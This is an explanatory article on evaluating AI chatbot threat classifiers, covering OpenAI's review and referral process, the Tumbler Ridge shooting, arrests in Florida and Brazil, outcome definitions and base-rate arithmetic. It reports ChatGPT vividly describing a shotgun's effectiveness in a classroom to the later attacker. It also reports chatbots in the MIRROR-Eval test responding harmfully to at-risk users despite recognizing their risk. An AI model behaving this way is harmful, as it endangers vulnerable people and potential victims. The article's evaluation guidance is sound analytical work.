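# How to evaluate threat classifiers when the outcomes are rare and arrive long after the flag

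## What does a threat classifier do, and why is it hard to tell whether it was right?

A threat classifier is an automated system that scores conversations or accounts for the risk that the user will seriously harm someone or themselves. Companies that offer AI chatbots run these systems because some people tell chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts, and a few of them go on to act. When a score passes a threshold set by the company, the system flags the conversation or account as needing attention. The company may then do nothing, ban the user, or report the user to the police.

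A flag amounts to a prediction about what a person may do later, away from the keyboard, and it can turn out to be right or wrong. The predicted event, such as an attack or a suicide attempt within a stated period, is called the outcome. Comparing flags with outcomes is hard, partly because of what happens to a flag after the classifier raises it.

### From a conversation to the police

The steps appear in *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2026. About two months earlier, someone whose account OpenAI had banned committed a mass shooting in Canada.

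Some of OpenAI's precautions are built into ChatGPT. The company trains the model to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer historical or factual questions with the operational detail left out. The model offers a helpline to users who express suicidal intent (988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain), according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Users get these replies immediately, without an employee having to read the exchange.

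Detection tools include blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. These methods suit content that someone has already catalogued. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), for example, describes using blocklists to find child sexual abuse material. A plan that a user is forming for the first time isn't in any catalogue, so the company also uses systems that respond to meaning. These include classifiers, which assess text, images and audio in real time, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer.

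A message that looks harmless alone may be worrying as part of a long conversation, or of several. For example, someone might ask how a lock works and, a week later, when a particular building is empty. So it matters whether a classifier scores single messages, whole conversations or everything an account has produced. Two classifiers that differ in this way predict different things.

A flag then goes to trained staff, who read the exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. A crime novelist and a man planning to shoot his colleagues can type the same sentence. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, or pass it on for more detailed review. They may also conclude that the user has broken the company's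 rules, may go on to commit violence, or both. The reviewer can judge whether a message breaks the rules by reading it, but the text is only evidence about whether the user will later hurt somebody.

When a case shows signs of potentially serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate it in more depth and assess the overall level of risk against set criteria, not by general impression. Only a limited number of cases reach this stage. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

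Most cases in which the company acts involve only the company and the user. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offence that merits a ban, and it may also close the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. An appeal can correct a mistake about whether the user broke the rules, such as when a chapter of a novel was taken for a real plan, but it can hardly show that a banned user would never have hurt anyone.

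Sometimes the company tells a third party. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but they may receive an email, text message or push notification when the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not reached parents. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support.

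The most serious step is a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. OpenAI refers users when their conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). When users may instead harm themselves, OpenAI says it responds with crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and the notices to parents.

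There is no single answer to whether the whole pipeline was right, because the software and the reviewers make separate decisions. The software may flag the right person and a reviewer may dismiss the flag. Or the software may flag far too many people, but the referrals look excellent because careful reviewers refer only a handful. Evaluators therefore have to state which decision they are assessing.

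### The people who read the flags

Every step after the automated one depends on people having time to do it. OpenAI has described the reviewers of conversations about harming others as "a small team", trained on its usage policies and authorised to ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to read through. OpenAI's account of April 2026 does not give the number of reviewers, the total number of flags or how long a flag waits before someone opens it, so an outsider cannot work out how large the backlog is or whether it is growing.

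OpenAI's investigators have not always looked for violence. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were losing touch with reality in their conversations with ChatGPT, the investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to the article. Influence operations still take up some of the investigators' effort, and members of the intelligence and investigations team presented their work on Chinese operations at an event on OpenAI's forum. It is unclear how much of that team's time goes to threats of violence.

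Staffing can affect where a company sets the classifier's threshold. Suppose ten reviewers can each read 60 flagged conversations a day, or 600 in total. If the classifier flags 900 a day, the queue grows by 300 a day. After ten days 3,000 flags are waiting, which is five days' work for the whole team even if no new flags arrive. The company can hire more people. It can also have reviewers take the highest scores first, but then the lower ones may wait indefinitely. Or it can raise the threshold until the classifier produces only 600 flags a day. That stops the queue from growing, but reviewers no longer see anyone whose score falls between the old threshold and the new one. A threshold chosen this way depends at least as much on the number of reviewers as on how much risk the company will tolerate.

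Delay also makes the records less useful. A flag that nobody has read has no human verdict. If a reviewer first reads it after an attack, they already know what the user did, and the pipeline was built to obtain a judgement made without that knowledge.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out one of Canada's worst mass shootings. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the result in a letter to the Canadian minister responsible for AI. The company found a violation and banned the account that month, but it made no referral because it did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so.

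The attack took place on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Canadian police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The earlier flag became public about ten days later. By 26 February, when O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had found a second account and concluded that it would now refer the first account under its revised criteria.

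On the simplest reading, the classifier was right, because it flagged an account whose owner went on to kill. The failure, if it was one, came later, when people reviewed the account and judged that it fell short of the threshold for a referral.

But suppose OpenAI had checked its flags in the ordinary way, by waiting a fixed time and then looking at what had happened. It would have counted this flag as a false alarm after 90 days, in September 2025, but as correct after a year, even though nothing about the classifier or the conversation had changed. The period within which an event counts as predicted is called the horizon, and whether this flag counts as correct depends on the horizon's length.

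Hindsight makes the case look easier than it may have been. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by an article about the attacker's alleged exchanges with ChatGPT, which included the chatbot's vivid description of a shotgun's effectiveness in a classroom (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). Anyone who reads such an exchange now knows that the user later carried out a shooting. A fair test of the June 2025 reviewers' judgment would show the material they saw to people who don't know the outcome, mixed with similar material from users who never hurt anyone, and check whether those people could pick out the attacker's.

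O'Leary's letter does not include the number of other accounts that drew the same kind of flag in the same month and belonged to people who did nothing afterwards. If there were five, the system was remarkably good, but if there were 50,000, referring each of them would have sent the police to a great many harmless people. The letter does include a promise to periodically assess the thresholds that the automated systems use for potential violence. That assessment cannot be based on one case, because it requires counts of the flags that were not followed by harm and of the people who did harm without being flagged.

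### Four boxes

The standard way to arrange those counts is a table with two rows and two columns. Take an everyday case first. A phone app sends an umbrella alert on some mornings, and the outcome is rain before midnight. Over 200 days the record looks like this:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| No alert | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

It rained on 20 of the 200 days, so the base rate of rain is 10 percent. The app warned of rain on 16 of those 20 days, so its sensitivity (called recall in machine-learning papers) is 80 percent. It sent no alert on 162 of the 180 dry days, so its specificity is 90 percent. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella cares most about how often an alert means rain, which is called precision, or positive predictive value in medical papers. It rained on 16 of the 34 days with an alert, so the app's precision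 is 47 percent. Slightly more than half the alerts were false alarms, even though the app's sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

Accuracy, the share of days on which the app was right, is a poor guide to how useful the app is. The app was right on 178 days, or 89 percent. An app that never sent an alert would be useless, yet it would have been right on all 180 dry days, or 90 percent.

The maker can also change the threshold. Suppose a lower one produces 60 alerts and catches 19 of the 20 wet days. Sensitivity rises to 95 percent, while precision drops to 32 percent and specificity to 77 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the user minds getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, which the table doesn't measure.

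In a two-by-two table of a threat classifier's results, the rows separate flagged people from unflagged people, and the columns separate those who had the outcome within the horizon from those who did not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flagged beforehand, specificity is the share of people without it whom the system did not flag, and precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The base rate is the share of the whole population who will have it. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, so many people drew no flag and did no harm that specificity can be very high even when there are many thousands of false alarms.

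The owner of the umbrella app can fill in the table by looking out of the window to see whether it rained. A chatbot company can easily count how many accounts its systems scored and how many they flagged, but those counts give only the totals at the right-hand edge. To fill in the four boxes inside, the company has to know what people did afterwards. Tumbler Ridge adds one case to the box for flags followed by the outcome, and it could be counted because the attack was so terrible that the attacker's name became public.

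Companies therefore have a strong incentive to use a substitute for the outcome, and the obvious one is the reviewer's verdict. A judgement used this way is called a proxy label. It is available soon after the flag, and for every flag that somebody reads. Suppose reviewers agree that 70 of 100 flagged conversations show serious risk. The company can then report a precision of 70 percent, but that figure measures how often the classifier agrees with the reviewers. Of those 100 users, one might go on to attack someone, or none might. The proxy can also err in the other direction. In June 2025, reviewers decided against referring the Tumbler Ridge account. An evaluation that took their decision as the truth would have marked the flag as a mistake, and tuning the classifier to match such decisions would have trained it to ignore similar accounts.

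Checking flags against real events avoids this, but it is hard for four reasons. Attacks and suicides are rare, so even a very large number of flags may contain only a few of them. They can happen months after the flag, and until they do, a correct flag looks the same as a false alarm. The company never learns of many of them, because it has the conversations but the police and the coroner have the records of what happened. The company also acts on what it sees, so when a user does no harm after a ban or a police visit, the user may never have been dangerous, or the response may have prevented the harm.

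## What should count as the outcome?

A company can score a flag by whether the text breaks one of its rules, whether a trained reader thinks the writer is dangerous, or whether the writer later hurts somebody. Any of these scores could be reported as the classifier's accuracy, and the three scores can differ greatly.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for an hour about a former business partner who, he says, ruined him. He has found the partner's new address, and on Sunday he drove past the house. He asks what time it gets dark at the end of the month. He makes no threat and asks for nothing the company prohibits, so a reviewer checking the conversation against the rules finds no violation. A psychologist who specialises in threats reads the same text and is worried, because the man has a grievance, is fixated on one person and has started to go near him. Five months later the two men meet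 by chance in a car park, and the user breaks the partner's jaw.

The answer is no under the rule check but yes according to the psychologist. Whether the outcome happened depends on the time horizon, as it did for Tumbler Ridge, and on whether a broken jaw counts as serious harm. It's also unclear whether a chance meeting in a car park is what the psychologist feared.

The right standard depends on the decision or claim it has to support. A company can justify a ban from the text alone, but someone has to judge the risk before a referral to the police. A claim that the classifier identifies people who will become violent has to be tested against actual violence, because an expert's opinion is only a proxy label.

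### Fixing the definition

"The user later hurts somebody" is too vague to use as an outcome. An evaluator has to define the outcome precisely before seeing any results, because afterwards they can pick the definition that makes the classifier look good.

The result also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose the man in the example wrote 30 flagged messages, in six conversations, on two accounts, and attacked one person once. An evaluation would record 30 correct flags if it counted messages, six if it counted conversations, two if it counted accounts, and one if it counted people. Counting messages lets a few talkative users dominate the result. The person is usually the right unit, because people carry out attacks, but it is also the hardest for a company to count. One person may have several accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, and a family may share one.

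Another decision is how severe an event must be to count. For suicide, the line could fall at thinking about it, attempting it or dying by it. For violence, it could fall at a threat, at preparation such as buying a weapon, or at an attack. A user who describes suicidal thoughts to a chatbot has already had them when the classifier reads the message, so scoring the classifier against suicidal thoughts tests recognition rather than prediction. The same is true of a threat made only to the chatbot, but a threat the user later makes to another person can serve as an outcome.

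The time horizon for counting outcomes should depend on the decision that the flag supports. OpenAI refers users to the police when it judges that harm is imminent, which means within days or weeks, so an attack eleven months later would be weak evidence that a referral was right. It might still show that a permanent ban was reasonable.

These choices change the results even when the flags stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million accounts, each belonging to a different person, and the company somehow learns what everyone did in the following year:

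| Outcome within a year | People who had it | Of these, flagged | Base rate | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to another person, or worse | 5,000 | 400 | 0.5% | 40% | 8% |
| Preparation for an attack, or worse | 300 | 40 | 0.03% | 4% | 13% |
| Attack | 10 | 4 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 40% |

The widest definition gives a precision 100 times that of the narrowest. But the 40 percent figure measures how often flagged people make threats, and 4,990 of the 5,000 people in the top row attacked nobody. Tuning the classifier to do better on that row would make it better at finding people who threaten others, but might make it worse at finding people who attack without warning anyone. A longer horizon also raises the base rate. If the ten attacks were spread evenly over the year, only two or three would fall within the first 90 days.

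A wide definition is still worth using, because ten attacks are too few to compare two classifiers reliably and a threat that reaches its target is itself a harm. It makes sense to publish a separate result for each row and not to describe success on the top row as success in predicting attacks.

Real figures for suicide show a similar gap. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT (cited in Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization (cited in Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *SuiChat-CN*). If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and they died by suicide at the world rate, about 1,350 of them would die in an average week. People who indicated a plan or intent would outnumber deaths by nearly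 900 to one. This ratio is rough, because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of humanity and many of the same people probably appear week after week. Still, even if a classifier found all 1.2 million, the company would know very little about which of them were going to die.

### Two arrests without an attack

In October 2026 OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo reports that OpenAI backed this claim with links to news stories about two arrests, one in Florida and one in Brazil. Neither man had carried out the attack he wrote about.

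In March 2026, the Florida man, a 25-year-old former financial analyst, began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He later threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself, and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and an officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning. When police then visited the woman, she told them he had pestered her by phone, text and social media since the breakup. She had kept screenshots of his messages, many of them abusive or threatening. These details come from 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting.

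The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies: aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years' probation and no prison term, and the court withheld a formal finding of guilt. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) also describes the plea agreement.

If the outcome is stalking, or a threat that reaches its target, this flag was correct. The best evidence is the woman's screenshots, which are independent of OpenAI's report. But the flag may not have been a prediction, because he may have been harassing her before the classifier flagged him. If the outcome is an attack, we don't know whether the flag was correct. His plea covers threats and stalking and doesn't settle whether he would have carried the threats out. He also had a strong reason to accept the deal,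 since the charges carried up to 25 years. If he set his deadline in March, as Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* suggests, it passed before the arrest with the woman unharmed. That is only slight evidence against an attack, because he could have set a later date.

There is less evidence outside the chat in the Brazilian case. For about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about what the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The case reached the state police on 16 June 2026, and they arrested him three days later as he left home. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that the police believed he would act the day after the arrest.

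Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope on his property. In Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a republished BBC report, the head of the cybercrime unit says that the police corroborated everything the platform gave them. The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. A court freed him after 54 days because the police investigation was taking too long, but it ordered electronic monitoring and barred him from contacting the boy or the boy's mother. In mid-September he faced no charges, and investigators were still examining his phone and waiting for forensic results, partly to learn whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had supposedly told ChatGPT.

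Bottles and rope are ordinary things to find on a farm, so whether the case counts as preparation depends heavily on those results. A message to a hired killer, sent before the arrest, would be strong evidence of preparation. Until something like that turns up, the case is unknown for both preparation and attack. A definition should also cover acts that would be both an attack and a suicide. In one message, the farmer considered shooting at police officers so that they would kill him.

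Other records make stronger claims. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the referral as having "plausibly prevented harm". A similar entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), credits the other arrest with the "prevention of potential harm". The OECD warns readers not to take such entries as its official view. "Plausibly" is fair, but to record either case as a prevented attack, an evaluator would need grounds for thinking that the man would have attacked if nobody had reported him.

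The arrests can't provide those grounds, because the flags caused them. The police went to both men because of OpenAI's report, which consisted of the flagged text. Suppose the police arrest 60 of every 100 people a company refers. If an arrest counts as the outcome, the referrals have a precision of 60 percent, even if none of the 100 would have hurt anyone. The figure would rise if the police became more cautious and fall if they became busier. An arrest is better evidence when the police make it for an independent reason, such as a neighbour's call, or when it uncovers facts that predate the report, which the Florida screenshots may show.

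If the outcome is an attack, neither man's case fits in an ordinary two-by-two table. Counting the cases as correct flags would let the company confirm its predictions by reporting people, but counting them as false alarms would penalise a referral that may have saved a child's life. Leaving them out would remove some of the most alarming flags from the evaluation. They need a separate category for flags followed by an intervention that may have changed what happened.

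### Labels from readers

Three tests published in 2026 avoid the problem of missing events by taking their labels from readers, some human and some AI. One tests whether a system can recognise risk in what a person has written. The other two mainly test a chatbot's reply.

The detection test is SuiChat-CN. Wang and colleagues collected 258,228 messages by 1,406 users from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide, and built 13,312 stretches of conversation around suspicious words. Each stretch has a label on a six-level scale that includes depressed mood, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. The rating depends heavily on context. A user who talks about dying after losing a game gets a low rating, while one who mentions "salt", slang for drugs, and wanting to "leave" gets a high one.

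Three psychology graduate students first labelled 300 examples independently. Their agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.73 after three rounds of revising the guidelines, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the main labelling, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.88. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and discarded cases that still had no consensus. They also had 17 language models label a pool of conversations. The models' agreement was only 0.42, and the researchers excluded the 36 percent of cases on which too few models agreed. Discarding unclear cases makes the test tidier, but a reviewer at a chatbot company has to decide those cases too.

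Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested on SuiChat-CN, had an average precision of 77 percent against the readers' labels. Nobody knows how many of the 1,406 users later attempted suicide, and it would be very hard to find out, because the researchers irreversibly scrambled the account names to protect the users.

VERA-MH, a test developed at the mental health company Spring Health, assesses chatbots' replies. To validate it, Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations, with language models playing both the user and the chatbot. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it noticed possible risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating 75 percent of the time. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between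 "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the rating scale.

The clinicians also rated how suicidal the simulated user seemed, which is closer to a threat classifier's job. Their ratings matched the risk level in the simulated user's instructions 72 percent of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatched ratings were lower than that level. The clinicians may have underestimated the risk, or the language model may have portrayed it poorly. Because the users were simulated, there was no later outcome to show which explanation was right.

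The third test, MIRROR-Eval, is larger and relies much less on human readers. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations with companion apps and general chatbots. GPT-5.4, a language model, labelled the user's risk and the chatbot's behaviour turn by turn. Six experts then judged the definitions in the scoring guide, but not the labelled conversations. Average approval was between 90 and 95 percent for the guide's three parts, although only four of the six accepted the definition of "early signs". The experts' approval of the guide is not evidence that GPT-5.4 applied it correctly.

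MIRROR-Eval shows that a chatbot can notice that someone is in danger and still respond harmfully, so detection and reply need separate tests. Grok 4.3 scored 85 percent on recognising the simulated users' risk, yet 82.5 percent of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. A company's background classifier could also miss a user to whom the chatbot replied very well, so a good score on a reply test is not a reason to trust the flags.

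OpenAI also measured agreement on replies, reporting in October 2025 that its own clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Although these percentages look close to the figures from the other tests, they are not adjusted for chance agreement. Two clinicians who each approved 70 percent of replies at random would agree 58 percent of the time.

### What agreement can establish

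Agreement among experts matters because, without it, whether the police hear about a user may depend on which reviewer was on shift. High agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough for different people to apply them the same way. It also makes the experts' verdicts a more reliable standard for checking a classifier, including on conversations it did not flag.

Agreement among experts doesn't show whether the people who worry them go on to do harm. The students who labelled SuiChat-CN's pilot examples agreed more after each revision of the guidelines, but they had learned nothing new about what happened to the users. Experts with similar training can also miss the same signs. If they have all learned to look for explicit threats, they will agree that a calm question about a building's opening hours is harmless, even when the man asking it is planning an attack. To find out how often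 that happens, an evaluator needs judgements that the experts recorded before the outcome was known and a reliable record of what each person did next.

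## Why are most flags false alarms, and when is that acceptable?

Most of a very good classifier's flags would turn out to be false alarms, even if a company had a complete record of what every user did in the year after being scored. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that a tiny error rate among the harmless produces more flags than a high detection rate among the dangerous.

### The arithmetic

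A hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, each belonging to a different person. Over the next year, 1,000 of these people will seriously hurt someone or themselves, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent.

The classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 future cases. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,999,000 people, which adds about 100,000 false alarms. Its precision is therefore about 0.8 percent, with about 125 false alarms for every correct flag.

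Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all users who are future cases and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are harmless but flagged. In the example, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.00001, or 0.000008, and the share who are harmless but flagged is 0.001 × 0.99999, or very nearly 0.001. Dividing 0.000008 by the sum of the two again gives 0.8 percent.

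A classifier with 99.9 percent specificity correctly leaves 99.9 percent of harmless people unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it is measured on flagged people, who are a very different group. Concluding from the specificity that 99.9 percent of flags are right is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

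The formula also shows that lowering the false-positive rate can raise precision far more than catching more cases. If the classifier caught all 1,000 cases, precision would rise only from 0.8 to 1 percent. If it instead flagged one harmless person in 10,000, down from one in 1,000, precision would rise to 7.4 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating how much rule-breaking material a platform carries. When such material is rare, the false-positive rate affects the estimate's error far more than the share of violations missed.

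Still, a flagged user has about a 1 in 126 chance of being a future case, compared with 1 in 100,000 before the flag.

### How strong does a flag have to be?

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a flag is as evidence, separately from the base rate. It is the probability that a future case draws a flag, divided by the probability that a harmless person does. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.001, or 800. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a flag raises them to 800 to 99,999, or about 1 to 125.

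In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) asks how large the likelihood ratio must be for a flag to be right at least half the time. The paper studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. If 3 percent of defendants will be rearrested for violence, the ratio must be at least 32, and if 1 percent will be, it must be at least 99. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. On the invented chatbot service, the ratio would have to be about 100,000.

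A ratio of 800 is therefore a generous assumption for the imaginary classifier. It may not be absurd, since a person's own description of what they plan to do is probably better evidence than their criminal record. But nobody should assume a figure like that without measuring it against real events.

A company can't raise the likelihood ratio by recalibrating the scores either. Recalibration rescales them so that, for example, about 5 percent of the people given a 5 percent risk have the outcome. This makes the probabilities more accurate, but Pollanen proves that the likelihood ratio stays the same at every corresponding threshold, because everyone stays in the same order.

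### Adding a human reviewer

A second source of evidence can help. Suppose people read all 100,800 flags, keep 75 percent of the true cases and reject 99 percent of the false ones. That leaves 600 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms, which raises precision from 0.8 to 37.5 percent.

The classifier produces about 276 flags a day, and ten reviewers who each read 60 a day could handle twice that. But the reviewers dismiss 200 people who will go on to do harm, in addition to the 200 the classifier missed, which lowers overall sensitivity to 60 percent.

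In odds form, the review has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.01, or 75, and the two stages together have a ratio of 800 × 75, or 60,000. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reviewer and the classifier make errors independently, both among harmless people and among true cases. For harmless people, this means that a false alarm from the classifier must not make a false alarm from the reviewer more likely.

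That is often doubtful. A company might measure the 99 percent by giving reviewers ordinary conversations about recipes and tax returns, which are easy to dismiss. But the harmless conversations in their queue are the one in 1,000 that the classifier scored as most dangerous: a chapter of a thriller, a long role-play, a bitter joke about strangling the boss. Many of these will look dangerous to a person too. In the work on policy-violating content, when experts checked the false positives of a language model that labelled posts, few were plainly innocent and most were borderline under the policy.

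Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 false flags are fiction or dark humour so convincing that reviewers reject only 70 percent of them, while they reject 99 percent of the other 90,000. Then 3,900 false alarms get through instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 37.5 percent to 13 percent. The share of all false flags that reviewers reject drops only from 99 percent to 96 percent.

Shared weaknesses have a different effect on the true cases. If reviewers can recognise 75 percent of all future cases, they will probably recognise more than 75 percent of the flagged ones, because the classifier will have already missed many of the quiet cases. Overall sensitivity would then be higher than 60 percent, though the classifier and the reviewers would both still miss the quiet cases.

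A company can partly address the problem by measuring its reviewers' performance on real flags rather than on ordinary conversations. It can also give reviewers information the classifier didn't have. For example, a reviewer who can see that the user has been revising the same thriller since March has good reason to reject a flag based on one chapter.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage review of real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read the conversations that the model had flagged but the app's own safety classifier had missed. In September 2025, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians, and they confirmed 45 of 276, or 16 percent. In December,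 the researchers required three flags in four, and the clinicians confirmed 35 of 68, or 51 percent. The stricter rule probably explains most of the increase, although the two batches came from different months. It also cut the number of conversations the clinicians had to read by three-quarters.

### Why a good test result may not survive real traffic

In the same study, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing which ones the language model had flagged. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. Under the three-in-four rule, the model had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2 percent and its precision 55 percent.

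Eleven flags are too few for a reliable percentage. A precision near one half is still believable here because the target content appeared in 1 percent of conversations, and because flags were judged by what the text contained, not by what the user did later. With the same likelihood ratio, about 119, precision would be 0.1 percent for an event that happens to one person in 100,000.

Many tests use a much higher share of real cases than 1 percent. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter built at the health company Verily on 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 simulated harmless ones. Sensitivity was 99.0 percent and specificity 99.2 percent. The filter made seven false alarms, so its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 99 percent. The researchers calculated that precision would fall to 72 percent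 if 2 percent of messages were crises.

Correcting for the base rate is easy, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on real traffic, and specificity in particular may not. The harmless messages in Verily's test were about topics such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results, which hardly anyone would mistake for a suicide threat. On 794 human-written messages from the suicide and self-harm material in an Nvidia dataset, the filter's specificity was 85.9 percent, which implies a precision of about 12 percent at the same 2 percent prevalence. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will produce too many false alarms to run without human oversight.

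*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of the mix of harmless cases from that of the base rate. Its detectors look for AI agents that an attacker has taken over, which is a different task, but the same arithmetic applies. With attacks fixed at 2 percent of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7 percent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 percent when they were all deliberately difficult. A company that publishes a precision figure should therefore describe the harmless conversations behind it, including how much fiction and joking they contained.

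Small tests also leave the false-positive rate uncertain. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 900 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 900, or 0.33 percent, which would mean 330,000 false flags on 100 million accounts. To tell a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, an evaluator needs tens of thousands of harmless examples, and they should come from real use.

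In the Verily comparison, a few messages made a large difference to projected precision. OpenAI's moderation model caught only 42 percent of the crises, yet its projected precision, 90 percent, was higher than the Verily filter's because it made one false alarm and the filter made seven.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Researchers often summarise a classifier with a single number, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of harmless people flagged, both of which rise as the threshold is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen future case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless person. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

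Even when a classifier's area under the ROC curve is 0.99, where 1 is perfect, an average of 1 percent of harmless people score higher than a given future case. On a service with 100 million accounts, a company working down from the highest score would have to review about a million harmless users, on average, before reaching that case.

The invented service can illustrate this with three possible thresholds:

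| Threshold | Sensitivity | Share of harmless people flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Loose | 95% | 2% | 950 | 2,000,000 | 0.05% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an ROC area of 0.97, but precision is below 4 percent at every point. On a printed ROC curve, the strict and middle points would both sit on the left-hand edge, so readers couldn't see that the middle point has ten times as many false alarms as the strict one.

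ROC area doesn't depend on the base rate, but precision falls as the outcome gets rarer. The detector of hijacked agents had an ROC area of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, its precision was 7.6 percent when attacks made up 2 percent of cases and 0.4 percent when they made up 0.1 percent. Pollanen gives approximate figures for a tool with an ROC area of 0.70: about 70 percent of its flags are correct if half the population has the outcome, 25 percent if a tenth does, and 10 percent if 3 percent do.

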